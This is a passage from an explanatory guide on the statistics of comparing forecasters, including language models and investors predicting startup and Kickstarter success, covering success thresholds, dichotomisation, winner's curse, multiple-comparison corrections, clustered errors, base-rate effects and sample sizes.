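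DIALECTIC ranks companies, so a fund can choose its own cut-off or review as many of the top companies as it has time for, which a system that gives only yes-or-no answers doesn't allow. This is useful only if the ranking is better than random. Bae and colleagues argue that missing a strong startup is worse than examining a weak one, which would favor a low cut-off.

The authors acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They write that performance was sensitive to the settings and to which startups were in the sample, as the gap between the two halves of the data showed. They also list the heavy filtering of the data and the small human baseline. Some company data came from a snapshot taken in January 2022, after some of the investment decisions, so it may include a little information from after those decisions, though they think this is unlikely to have mattered much. The simple language-model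 baseline may have seen some of the companies in its training data, which would overstate its performance. All the startups were European and at an early stage. Finally, an investor can help a company succeed, and a test on past data cannot show how the startups would have done with different backers.

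## How does the definition of success change the result?

Every score so far uses a fixed success threshold. If the evaluator changes that threshold, the ranking of A and B can reverse even though their forecasts stay the same.

Lowering the success threshold, which applies to outcomes, raises the base rate and so lowers the always-no score. It doesn't change the flags, because those depend on the decision cut-off, which applies to forecasts. The two are easy to confuse, but lowering the cut-off adds flags without changing the base rate or the always-no score.

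### Three thresholds for the same forty projects

Suppose the six successes among the 40 projects are the ones that raised at least $50,000. Four more projects raised between $20,000 and $50,000, and A flagged one of these while B flagged three. If the evaluator lowers the threshold to $20,000, all four become successes, so flagging them becomes correct and not flagging them becomes wrong. A gains one correct call and loses three, B gains three and loses one, and always-no loses four.

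Suppose also that only three projects raised $100,000 or more, and that A and B each flagged two of them. The table shows the results at all three thresholds.

| | $20,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 10 (25%) | 6 (15%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| A's hits and false alarms | 4 and 1 | 3 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
| B's hits and false alarms | 7 and 3 | 4 and 6 | 2 and 8 |
| A's correct calls | 33 | **35** | 36 |
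| B's correct calls | **34** | 32 | 31 |
| Always-no's correct calls | 30 | 34 | **37** |

B comes first at $20,000, A at $50,000 and always-no at $100,000.

A and B disagree on the same nine projects at every threshold, because a disagreement depends only on their flags. The threshold affects which of them was right. A was right on four of the nine at $20,000, six at $50,000 and seven at $100,000. The exact p-values are 1, 0.51 and 0.18, so luck could easily explain any of these leads.

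Part of the change comes from how many projects each forecaster flagged, rather than from skill. B flagged five more than A, so A would win by five calls if the threshold were so high that no project succeeded, and B would win by five if it were so low that every project did. The $100,000 threshold is close to the first case, because both forecasters have two hits and A's whole lead comes from B's extra false alarms.

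The leader on Peirce's score, which corrects for random flagging, also changes with the definition of success. B leads at $20,000 (0.60 to 0.37) and $50,000 (0.49 to 0.44), but A leads at $100,000 (0.59 to 0.45).

B may have flagged ten projects because it used a lower threshold for success. If the evaluator doesn't tell the forecasters what counts as success, the comparison partly tests how well they guess the definition.

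### What a threshold discards

With a threshold of $50,000, a project that raised $49,900 counts as a failure, just like one that raised $10. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, object to medical researchers splitting measurements into high and low for the same reason. The analysis treats two patients just either side of the line as very different, although they are very similar.

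Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated how much information such a split discards. Take a forecast score and an outcome that both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of *r*. If an evaluator cuts the outcome in two, leaving a share *p* of the cases above the line, the correlation shrinks to

*r* × *h* / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *h* is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. A cut at the mean leaves 80% of the correlation. A cut one standard deviation above the mean, which makes 16% of the cases successes, leaves only 66%. The 40 projects, with a base rate of 15%, are close to the second case.

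Cohen also worked out the effect on power, the chance that a test detects a relation that exists. The table gives the results for 40 cases and a true correlation of 0.30.

| What the evaluator cuts in two | Remaining correlation | Power | Uncut cases with the same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 47% | 40 |
| The outcome, at the mean | 0.24 | 31% | 25 |
| The outcome, one standard deviation above the mean | 0.20 | 24% | 19 |
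| Both the outcome and the forecast, at the mean | 0.19 | 21% | 16 |

Scoring yes-or-no forecasts against yes-or-no outcomes splits both into two categories, as in the last row. Because success is rare among the 40 projects, the loss of information would be larger than in that row. Cohen estimates that the loss can be equivalent to discarding up to two-thirds of the sample.

These figures assume normal distributions, but the money raised by projects isn't normally distributed. A few huge successes would dominate a correlation based on dollar amounts, and Cohen concedes that in extremely skewed data, splitting a variable in two can even raise the correlation. But taking logarithms or ranks also reduces the influence of extreme values and, unlike splitting, keeps the order of the other projects.

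*Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) found losses of a similar size when researchers split the variables they use to predict an outcome. Splitting a normally distributed predictor at the median is like discarding a third of the data, and splitting a skewed (exponential) one is like discarding about half. Altman and Royston add that using four or five groups can lose quite little, so an evaluator who dislikes raw amounts could sort the outcomes into that many grades instead.

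### When the outcome really is yes or no

Some payoffs do depend on reaching a threshold. Kickstarter's *Why is funding all-or-nothing?* explains that no money changes hands unless a project reaches its goal. One of the 30 projects that Csaszar and colleagues used, a basketball app, raised $15,600 against a goal of $15,500. With $101 less, its creators would have received nothing. An app for checking animal welfare attracted $13,172 in pledges, but its goal was $25,000, so its creators received nothing, while a music app passed its $10,000 goal with $11,165. For these creators, a yes or no describes the outcome better than the amount pledged does.

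Kickstarter's goals also have the advantage that creators cannot change them after launch. But creators choose their own goals, and a lower goal makes success easier.

*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) gives other examples of binary payoffs, such as the result of a referendum or whether one patient survives for a stated period. Sales of a new product are not binary, and Taleb argues that a good yes-or-no record in such cases need not bring good results, because of how the payoffs are distributed. If large outcomes are very rare, as in a normal distribution, the cases that pass a high threshold mostly pass it by a small margin, so counting them is nearly as good as adding up their payoffs. But if the share of cases above a threshold *K* is proportional to *K* to the power −*α*, with *α* above 1, the cases above *K* average *α* /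 (*α* − 1) times *K*, however high *K* is. With *α* at 1.15, as in one of Taleb's illustrations, they average 7.7 times the threshold.

The Kickstarter projects had a similar pattern. Four of the 30 raised more than $50,000, and they averaged about $281,000, 5.6 times that threshold. A forecaster who found only the smallest of the four ($74,373) would have as many hits as one who found only the largest ($481,926).

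The yes-or-no decision to invest calls for a decision cut-off but not a success threshold, because an investor who backs a project receives whatever it earns. A better argument for a success threshold is that the amounts may be unknown. Nobody can observe what a private startup is worth between funding rounds, but an evaluator can usually find out whether it raised a Series A.

### Choosing the threshold after the results

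The evaluator of the 40 projects could defend a success threshold of $20,000, $50,000 or $100,000, since all are round numbers. Someone selling B's forecasts could look at the results, choose $20,000 and truthfully report that B was right 34 times out of 40, compared with 33 for A and 30 for always-no. Readers couldn't tell that B did worse than both A and always-no at the other two thresholds.

Trying several thresholds for success is a hidden multiple comparison, because each threshold is another chance to get a good result by luck. If three independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 14%. Thresholds on the same outcomes are not independent, so the chance with three of them would be lower, but an evaluator can try many more. According to Royston and colleagues, researchers who try every possible cutpoint on a predictor and keep the one with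 the lowest p-value get false positives 25% to 50% of the time instead of 5%.

Searching for the best cutpoint also exaggerates the effect. In data on 207 patients with liver disease, Royston and colleagues looked for the age that best separated high-risk from low-risk patients. The best cutpoint was 65 after adjustment for other risk factors, and the older patients appeared to die at 4.2 times the rate of the younger ones. The researchers then split the data in half, picked the best cutpoint in each half and applied it to the other. Over 50 random splits, the median estimate was 1.8 times.

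Using a cutoff from an earlier study does little to prevent cherry-picking. Breast cancer researchers had used 19 different cutpoints for a single tumor measurement, so they could cite a published study for almost any choice.

The simplest remedy is to write down the threshold before the forecasters make their predictions. If several thresholds are reasonable, the evaluator can name them all in advance and report every result. For the 40 projects, the evaluator would report that A beat B at $50,000 and $100,000, that B beat A at $20,000, and that none of these differences was significant. If one forecaster had led at every plausible threshold, the choice of threshold would not affect which one ranked higher.

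If the forecasters rank the projects, the evaluator can try every possible threshold for success. Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, propose calculating AUC (the chance that a success ranks above a failure) at each threshold and showing the ROC curves in sequence. They then average the AUCs, giving the most weight to thresholds that split the cases evenly. If there are no ties, this average equals (*ρ* + 1) / 2, where *ρ* is Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Spearman's correlation therefore summarizes a forecaster's performance over all success thresholds.

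### Seven definitions of startup success

Researchers who forecast startup success have not agreed on a threshold. Bae and colleagues list ten machine-learning studies that state a threshold, and these use seven different definitions. Antretter and colleagues (2019) counted any company that survived for five years. Two other teams required a Series A or later round within one year. Żbikowski and Antosiuk (2021) accepted an acquisition, a stock market listing or a Series B round, and Maarouf and colleagues (2025) accepted an acquisition, a listing or funding. Ozince and Ihlamur (2024) and Xiong and colleagues (2024) required more than $500 million. A company that raised its Series A after three years and is still trading modestly would count as a success in some of these studies and a failure in others.

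The accuracy figures from such studies are not comparable. For five of them, Bae and colleagues also give sensitivity and precision, and the three figures together determine the base rate of the test set. If *b* is the base rate, misses make up *b* × (1 − sensitivity) of all cases, and false alarms make up *b* × (sensitivity / precision − sensitivity). Since these are all the errors,

*b* = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × sensitivity + sensitivity / precision)

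The base rates below are approximate because the formula uses rounded figures. The last column gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome.

| Study | Success means | Accuracy | Implied base rate | Best constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antretter and colleagues | Surviving five years | 76% | 68% | 68% |
| Ozince and Ihlamur | Over $500 million | 67% | 52% | 52% |
| Maarouf and colleagues | Acquisition, listing or funding | 74% | 35% | 65% |
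| Żbikowski and Antosiuk | Acquisition, listing or Series B | 85% | 16% | 84% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Over $500 million | 88% | 10% | 90% |

Xiong and colleagues have the highest accuracy in the table, but their method is the only one less accurate than a constant guess. Ozince and Ihlamur have the lowest accuracy, but their method is about 15 points more accurate than a constant guess. Both teams used the same success threshold, so their base rates differ because of how they assembled their test sets. Sharing a definition of success therefore doesn't by itself make two accuracy figures comparable.

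When a definition has a deadline, startups that succeed soon after it also count as failures. In Bae and colleagues' data, a startup that raised its Series A in October 2025 would count as a failure, because they checked on September 1. They acknowledge that a yes-or-no label doesn't fully capture how ventures turn out, and suggest that later studies use several levels of success or a continuous measure.

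### Ranking thirty Kickstarter projects

Csaszar and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each forecaster's ranking and the final ranking by money raised in their Kickstarter tournament, so they needed no success threshold. With a threshold, the test would have depended on which one they chose. Eleven of the 30 projects reached their goals, eight raised more than $20,000 and four raised more than $50,000, so a forecaster who always said no would have been right 63%, 73% or 87% of the time, depending on which of these counted as success.

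All the forecasters read the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the project's name and the money pledged so far. Each of the 19 language models made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of projects in both orders, and the researchers ranked the projects by number of wins. Each manager judged three pairs, and the researchers combined the answers into one crowd ranking. The three investors ranked all 30 projects on paper during a recorded video call, so that they couldn't use AI. The researchers posted the forecasts online before anyone knew the outcomes.

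| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Share of the top-five value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 50% |
| Crowd of managers | 0.19 | 85% |

Gneiting and Walz's formula converts the correlations of 0.74 and 0.45 to average AUCs of about 0.87 and 0.73. Gemini 2.5 Pro put 79% of the pairs in the right order. The paper gives both 67% and roughly 60% as the best investor's share of correctly ordered pairs, and 67% fits the correlation better.

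Gemini's lead over the best investor has a p-value of 0.063, which the researchers obtained by resampling the 30 projects 10,000 times. They count it as significant because they use a 10% level. It is not significant at the usual 5% level, even without correcting for choosing the best of 19 models after seeing the results. Gemini's lead over the crowd is much clearer, with a p-value of 0.001. The tournament is good evidence that the best models rank such projects better than a crowd of managers does, but weaker evidence that they beat a good investor.

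The last column of the table shows the money raised by each forecaster's top five projects as a share of the money raised by the five projects that did best, which is closer to what an investor cares about. A random choice would average 18.9%. The crowd did far better on this measure than the best investor, although its overall ranking was much worse. Csaszar and colleagues explain that the crowd mostly misranked mediocre projects, while the investor failed to put some of the most valuable ones at the top.

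The measure depends almost entirely on two projects, though. A keyboard controller worn as a ring and a modular vacuum cleaner together raised $911,000, 78% of the top-five total. A forecaster with both in its top five scores at least 78%, while a forecaster with only one scores at most 66%. That is why twelve forecasters scored above 83% and all the others scored 50% or less. The crowd, at 85%, picked both projects, and the investor, at 50%, picked one. A difference of one project is little evidence that the crowd is better at finding big winners.

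Rank correlation has the opposite weakness, since it counts differences that no investor would care about. Six of the projects raised less than $100 each, yet the order in which a forecaster ranks them affects its score. Without a success threshold, an evaluator still has to decide which differences between outcomes matter.

The researchers repeated the tournament with 26 new projects and only the language models. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored about 0.69, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 0.63. Across the 19 models, standings in the two rounds correlated at about 0.54. The 95% interval would be roughly 0.1 to 0.8 if the models were independent, but it should be wider because five of them are versions of GPT-5. The new projects were also harder to rank, since 15% of the pairs finished within $100 of each other, compared with 5% in the first round. The best models in the first round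 were mostly still among the best in the second, but their exact order changed. The second round had no human forecasters, so the evidence for Gemini's lead over the best investor still comes only from the first 30 projects.

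## What makes a small test look more conclusive than it is?

An evaluator can make luck look like skill by choosing the success threshold or the forecaster after seeing the results, or by tuning a forecaster on the cases used to score it. Counting related cases as separate makes a test look larger than it is. A test set with unusually many successes makes a forecaster's "yes" predictions look more reliable than they will be in practice.

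### The best of twenty forecasters

Suppose that 20 forecasters each have a true accuracy of 85% and that their errors are independent. Any one of them has a 4.9% chance of getting 38 or more of 40 projects right. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁰ = 63%

On average, the best of the 20 forecasters gets 37.8 of the 40 projects right, an accuracy of 94.5%. That overstates the winner's accuracy by almost ten points, an error statisticians call the winner's curse. On the next 40 projects, the winner should fall back to about 85%.

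Real forecasters are not independent, because they read the same information and find the same cases easy. If the 20 were five groups of four identical forecasters, the chance that at least one would score 38 or more would be 22%. If all 20 were identical, it would be 4.9%, the same as for a single forecaster. Correlation therefore reduces the winner's curse, but luck still affects the scores, because an easy set of projects would raise them all together.

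Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the winner's curse on 14 public rankings of language models. They repeatedly drew a random sample of the tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far the new winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. Each sampled task kept the results of every model, so the method allows for correlation between the models' results. On two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each, the top score was too high by an estimated 3.1 and 3.9 points. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points, more than the gain in 7 of the 13 records set there in 2025.

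The correction was checked by choosing the winner on half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half. The winner's first score was off by 2.4 points on average, and the correction reduced this error to 0.7 points.

Readers cannot correct a score for attempts they don't know about. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The same bias can favor human experts. For example, Wen and colleagues used the test cases to choose the experts for their best-expert figure.

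### Correcting for many comparisons

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. A forecaster with a true accuracy of 85% has a 1.2% chance of getting at least 39 of 40 cases right. With 20 forecasters, the corrected p-value for that score is 0.24, and only a perfect score would be significant (0.03). Comparing every pair among ten forecasters takes 45 comparisons, so the smallest lead that can be significant under the exact test rises from six correct calls to eleven.

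Holm's method is less strict but gives the same guarantee of at most a 5% chance of any false positive. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that isn't significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. That suits someone who is screening many forecasters and will test the promising ones again.

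Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, compared all 36 pairs of nine language models using their published scores on MMLU, an exam with 14,042 questions, and applied Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant, although each of the three had a p-value of about 0.02 to 0.03 when tested alone. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not use a paired test, which might have separated more of the models.

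With only a few dozen cases, correcting for multiple comparisons can leave almost no statistically significant differences. Evaluators who care about one comparison should name it in advance, and those who pick a winner should score that forecaster again on new cases.

### Why the best entrant often loses

Suppose one forecaster has a true accuracy of 90% and 19 others have 85%, again with independent errors. On 40 projects, the best forecaster would beat any particular rival about 70% of the time, but it would come first alone only 14% of the time and tie for first another 15%.

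Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament in which 300 contestants gave probabilities for 100 yes-or-no questions and were scored by squared error. Each contestant had a typical error between 0 and 30 percentage points, and stated the true probability plus or minus that error at random. In head-to-head comparisons, a contestant whose typical error was ten points smaller than the opponent's won about 90% of the time. Yet the winner of the whole tournament was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best contestants never won.

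The best contestants all give nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants' forecasts vary more, and a few happen to err toward what actually occurs. Aldous illustrates this with 100 questions, each with a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 25 (lower is better). A forecaster who answers 40% or 60% at random averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. With hundreds of such contestants, a few will score about three standard deviations better than their average, so the winning score should be around 23.

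In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) calculates that a forecaster whose probabilities are off by ten percentage points has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. The same formula gives about 26% for 40 questions. MacKay won a university department's World Cup forecasting tournament in 2010 by 0.002 points per match, a tenth of the margin that would have been convincing, and concluded that the win was probably luck.

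The paradox depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous made even the best ones inaccurate, better contestants were again more likely to win, although winners were still less concentrated at the top than one might expect. In the simulation, contestants also err independently, whereas real forecasters often misread the same evidence in the same way. Aldous also cites research showing that winning is not always luck. In a series of real tournaments, the top performers stayed highly accurate over hundreds of new questions, two years in a row.

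### Tuning on a few successes

Developers often try several prompts or decision cut-offs and keep the one that scores best. If ten prompts each flag ten cases, each has a true precision of 40%, and their results are independent, the best will have a measured precision of 64% on average. Real prompts for the same model share many of their flags, so the exaggeration is usually smaller.

*LLM-AR* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) measured the drop on new cases. In the paper's system, a language model writes rules for recognizing successful founders, and a logic program uses them to calculate probabilities of success and failure. The system flags a founder if the probability of success is above one cut-off and the probability of failure is below another. The data cover 6,000 founders, 10% of them successful. The researchers divided the founders into four folds. They used two to write the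 rules, one for validation (choosing the rules and cut-offs) and one for the final test, and repeated this for all 12 possible arrangements.

| Arrangements | Validation precision | Test precision |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 66.2% | 59.5% |
| The three with the highest validation precision | 82% | 52% |
| The three with the lowest | 51% | 55% |

Mean sensitivity fell from 9.7% to 8.7%. Sensitivity was so low that each validation precision depended on only 7 to 27 flagged founders, judging by the published percentages. The highest figures were mostly luck, as the second row shows. Precision fell by an average of 6.7 points, as it would if tuning had inflated the validation figures, but it rose in five of the 12 arrangements, so the size of tuning's effect is uncertain. The researchers rightly use the test figure of 59.5% as their main result.

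Qu (2026), in *From Ideas to Actions*, tested a system that judges a startup idea by researching its market and its defenses against competitors. Precision was 73% on the 198 companies Qu used to choose the cut-off, but 53% on another 198. Precision on a larger sample later fell between the two, so the second sample was probably somewhat unlucky. Qu also fitted more flexible scoring rules, with up to 30 parameters. They beat the simple rule on the companies used for fitting but did worse than it on the others.

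Medical screening tests have the same problem. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* combines data on 44,503 people from 100 studies. Choosing the best cut-off and estimating accuracy on the same small sample exaggerated sensitivity, but changed specificity by at most a percentage point. A typical study has only about 20 people with depression, so a few lucky cases can change the sensitivity a lot.

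The standard remedy is to tune on some cases and test on others. But splitting the 40 projects in half would leave about three successes in each half, too few for tuning or testing.

### Cases that share their luck

The usual standard error assumes that the cases are independent. But projects from the same year or sector share booms and slumps, so a forecaster can be right or wrong about many of them for the same reason.

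*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for related cases. Suppose the 40 projects come from ten sectors, four from each. A's three misses were all in a sector that boomed unexpectedly, and its two false alarms were both in one that slumped.

1. Subtract A's accuracy of 0.875 from each result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). A correct call becomes +0.125 and a wrong one −0.875.
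2. Add these up within each sector. The eight sectors without errors come to +0.5 each, the booming sector to −2.5 and the slumping one to −1.5.
3. Square the ten sums and add them: 8 × 0.25 + 6.25 + 2.25 = 10.5.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of projects: 3.24 / 40 = 0.081.

The standard error is 8.1 percentage points instead of 5.2, so these 40 projects give about as much information as 17 independent ones. The largest difference in Miller's real examples was on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

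Clustering can also weaken A's lead over B. Five of A's six wins were failures that B flagged. If four of those failures were in one sector that did badly, they reflect a single event. Counting it once would turn A's six-to-three lead into a three-to-three tie.

With groups of equal size, the variance is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. Even a small correlation matters when the groups are large. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found that the typical correlation between tasks from the same software project in SWE-bench Verified was only about 0.04. Even so, forty tasks from two projects gave an estimate only about as precise as 26 random tasks would.

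Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu also tried a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. On a math test with ten groups of questions, its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, they contained it 53% of the time with two groups and never with one. Similarly, if all 40 projects are from one year, the data can't be used to estimate how much results vary between years. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from earlier evaluations and widens the ordinary interval to match, which brought coverage for single-attempt accuracy back to between 93% and 98%.

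A single event can also affect many of the answers in a test, and therefore which forecaster ranks first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of forecasting 2025 political events before the 2024 US election. An honest forecaster averages over both possible election winners. One that treats a single winner as certain will do very badly if it is wrong, but it has a better chance of ranking first because one lucky guess improves many answers. The paper recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods, with different starting dates, so that no single event affects every test.

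### Ten runs on forty cases

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so evaluators often run them several times. Ten runs on 40 cases produce 400 answers, but these still cover only 40 cases. Miller recommends averaging the answers for each case, then calculating the standard error from the 40 averages.

Miller gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. One-third of the variance comes from which questions are in the test, and two-thirds comes from randomness in the answers. Repeated runs reduce only the variance from randomness in the answers.

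| Test | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 40 cases, one run | 7.9 points |
| 40 cases, ten runs | 5.0 points |
| 400 cases, one run | 2.5 points |

Ten runs on 40 cases are as informative as one run on 100 cases, and even unlimited runs on those 40 would only be as informative as one run on 120. If the model gives the same answers every time, extra runs add nothing. Extra runs also can't average out luck in the outcomes, because each project succeeds or fails only once.

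### A test set with too many successes

Evaluators often add successes to a test set because they would otherwise have too few. This makes sensitivity easier to measure, but it also raises precision. If a forecaster keeps the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives its precision at any base rate *b*:

precision = sensitivity × *b* / (sensitivity × *b* + false alarm rate × (1 − *b*))

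A's precision was 60% on the 40 projects, where 15% succeeded. With a base rate of 2%, 1,000 projects would include 20 successes and 980 failures. A would flag 10 of the successes and about 58 of the failures, so its precision would be 10/68, or 15%. This estimate is very uncertain because A's false alarm rate is based on just two false alarms. The interval for that rate alone would allow a precision from about 5% to almost 40%.

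To compare language models with investors in VCBench, Chen and colleagues multiplied the investors' real-world precision by about 4.7, the ratio of the test's 9% base rate to the market's 1.9%. The formula for converting precision from one base rate to another gives somewhat lower figures.

| | Precision at 1.9% | Scaled linearly to 9% | From the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, a startup accelerator | 3.2% | 15.2% | 14.4% |
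| Top-tier venture firms | 5.6% | 26.5% | 23.2% |

Linear scaling therefore overstates the investors' precision, and GPT-4o's lead over the top firms would be larger with the formula (29.1% against 23.2%). The error is worse for more precise forecasters. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest precision of the nine models, 59.1%. Scaling that down linearly to the market rate gives 12%, but the formula gives 22%. (That precision is itself the best of nine, and it comes from only about 42 flags among 9,000 founders.)

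But the formula is valid only if the false alarm rate stays the same outside the test, which is doubtful here. VCBench counts a company as a failure only if it raised between $100,000 and $4 million and then made little progress. A company that raised $50 million and never reached $500 million is in neither group, although its founder may look much like a successful one. GPT-4o's false alarm rate was about 3.9%. If it were 5.3% among all founders, the model's precision at the market rate would be no better than the top firms'. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that precision doesn't scale linearly and that investors choose from a different pool of startups.

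Qu's study has a larger gap between the success rate in its full cohort and the rate in its benchmark. Of the 37,569 companies in the full cohort, 4.1% had succeeded, 42.9% had failed and 53.0% were ambiguous, mostly because they were still active without a clear result. Qu excluded the ambiguous companies and built a benchmark of 96 successes and 300 failures, a base rate of 24.2%.

On this benchmark, Qu's system had 62 hits and 37 false alarms. An ordinary language model, given only a short description of each company, had 7 hits and 1 false alarm. Qu compared them on F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. The table shows both scores recalculated at other base rates, assuming sensitivity and false alarm rates stay the same.

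| Base rate | System's precision | System's F0.5 | Language model's precision | Language model's F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.2%, the benchmark | 63% | 0.63 | 88% | 0.27 |
| 8.7%, the cohort without ambiguous companies | 33% | 0.37 | 68% | 0.25 |
| 4.1%, with ambiguous companies as failures | 18% | 0.21 | 48% | 0.23 |

The system's large lead disappears in the last row, but one more false alarm would reduce the language model's F0.5 there from 0.23 to 0.19, so the row doesn't show that the language model is better. Some of the ambiguous companies will also succeed eventually, so the scores in the last row may be too low. But companies that are still active may look more promising than the failures in the benchmark. The system would then flag more of them, and its precision could be even lower. Qu states that the benchmark scores do not estimate performance at the cohort's real success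 rate.

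## How many cases would settle the comparison?

Suppose the sample reflects the true rates, so that A is 7.5 percentage points more accurate than B and they disagree on 22.5% of projects. An evaluator would then need about 310 projects to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With 40 projects, A's lead would be significant only about 9% of the time under the exact test and about 14% under the mid-p version.

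### From disagreements to a sample size

The number of cases needed depends on *q*, the share of cases on which the forecasters disagree, and *d*, the true difference in their accuracy. If each case is scored +1, −1 or 0, as in the interval for A's lead, the scores have a mean of *d* and a variance of *q* − *d*². If A and B were equally accurate, the mean would be 0 and the variance would be *q*.

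1. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the average score over *n* cases is significant if it is at least 1.96 × √(*q*/*n*) from zero.
2. The observed average varies around *d* with a standard error of √((*q* − *d*²)/*n*). It passes the line in step 1 in 80% of samples if *d* is 0.84 standard errors beyond that line.
3. So *d* has to equal 1.96 × √(*q*/*n*) + 0.84 × √((*q* − *d*²)/*n*). Solving for *n* gives

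*n* = (1.96√*q* + 0.84√(*q* − *d*²))² / *d*²

The 80% is the test's power. It is the conventional choice and the default in Stata's command for this calculation, *power pairedproportions*. For A and B, the formula gives (0.930 + 0.394)² / 0.0056, or 312 cases. A and B would disagree on about 70 of these, and A would be right on about 47 of those.

| True difference in accuracy | 10% disagreement | 22.5% disagreement | 40% disagreement |
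|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 312 | 705 | 1,254 |
| 10 points | 77 | 175 | 312 |
| 20 points | impossible | 42 | 77 |

Halving the difference between two forecasters roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. A test with 40 cases can therefore reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. When 15% of projects succeed, even a perfect forecaster is only 15 points more accurate than one that always predicts no. These figures assume the large-sample version of McNemar's test. Fagerland and colleagues found that the mid-p version needs at most three more cases than the large-sample version, while the exact test has considerably less power.

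For the next test, *d* should be the smallest difference that would change the investor's decision. The 7.5-point figure is too uncertain to use, because it comes from only 40 projects and its interval runs from −8 to +23.

*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits on the disagreement rate between two medical tests, and the same arithmetic works for forecasters. When forecaster A is 87.5% accurate and B is 80% accurate, the rate is 7.5% if A is right whenever B is, and 27.5% if their errors are unrelated. The evaluator would need about 100 cases at a rate of 7.5% and about 380 at 27.5%.

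The evaluator can count the cases where the two forecasters' flags differ as soon as the forecasts are in, possibly years before the outcomes. With nine such disagreements, the evaluator could have worked out at the start that A would need to win eight of them.

This also means the evaluator needs outcomes only for the projects on which the forecasters disagree. To compare A and B on 312 projects, the evaluator could follow up the 70 or so disagreements and ignore the rest. This could save a lot of money when finding an outcome means paying researchers to carry out an idea. The 70 outcomes would show which forecaster is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is or whether either beats always-no.

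### How many successes?

Estimating sensitivity takes more cases, because only successes count. With *m* successes and a true sensitivity of *s*, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*) on each side. It is widest when *s* is 50%, and keeping it within 10 points then takes

*m* = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² = 96 successes

That means about 640 projects at a base rate of 15%, and about 5,000 at the 1.9% that Chen and colleagues give for startups.

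Confirming B's lead in sensitivity would take about 930 projects, three times as many as confirming A's lead in accuracy. This assumes that, as in the sample, B finds 67% of successes, A finds 50%, and they disagree on half of them. The paired formula, applied to successes alone, then gives a requirement of 139 successes, which is about how many 930 projects would produce.

When medical researchers test a prediction model on new patients, a rule of thumb is to include at least 100 people who have the event and 100 who don't. Vergouwe and colleagues proposed it in 2005. According to *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, they suggested it for a logistic regression model with six predictors.

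In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) reached a similar number by a different method. They used the records of about two million British patients to test six published models that predict heart disease or diabetes. They drew 10,000 samples at each of several sizes, with 5 to 1,000 events per sample, and compared the results with those from the full data. With 100 events, more than 80% of the samples gave a c-index (a version of AUC for events that happen over time) within 5% of the true value. The c-index's confidence intervals reached their stated coverage only as the number of events approached 200. Collins and colleagues recommend at least 100 events and preferably 200.

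They also found published studies that fell far short. One tested a model on 155 surgical patients, of whom eight died, and reported a c-index of 0.95 with an interval from 0.91 to 0.99. Another had a single event and reported a c-index of 1.00 with an interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

Riley, Snell, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue that such rules are only a starting point. Precision also depends on the spread of the model's predictions and on which measure researchers want to estimate. Their example is a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, as about 43% do.

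| What the study has to estimate | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit (hits minus weighted false alarms) at a 10% cut-off | 38 | 16 |
| AUC | 347 | 149 |
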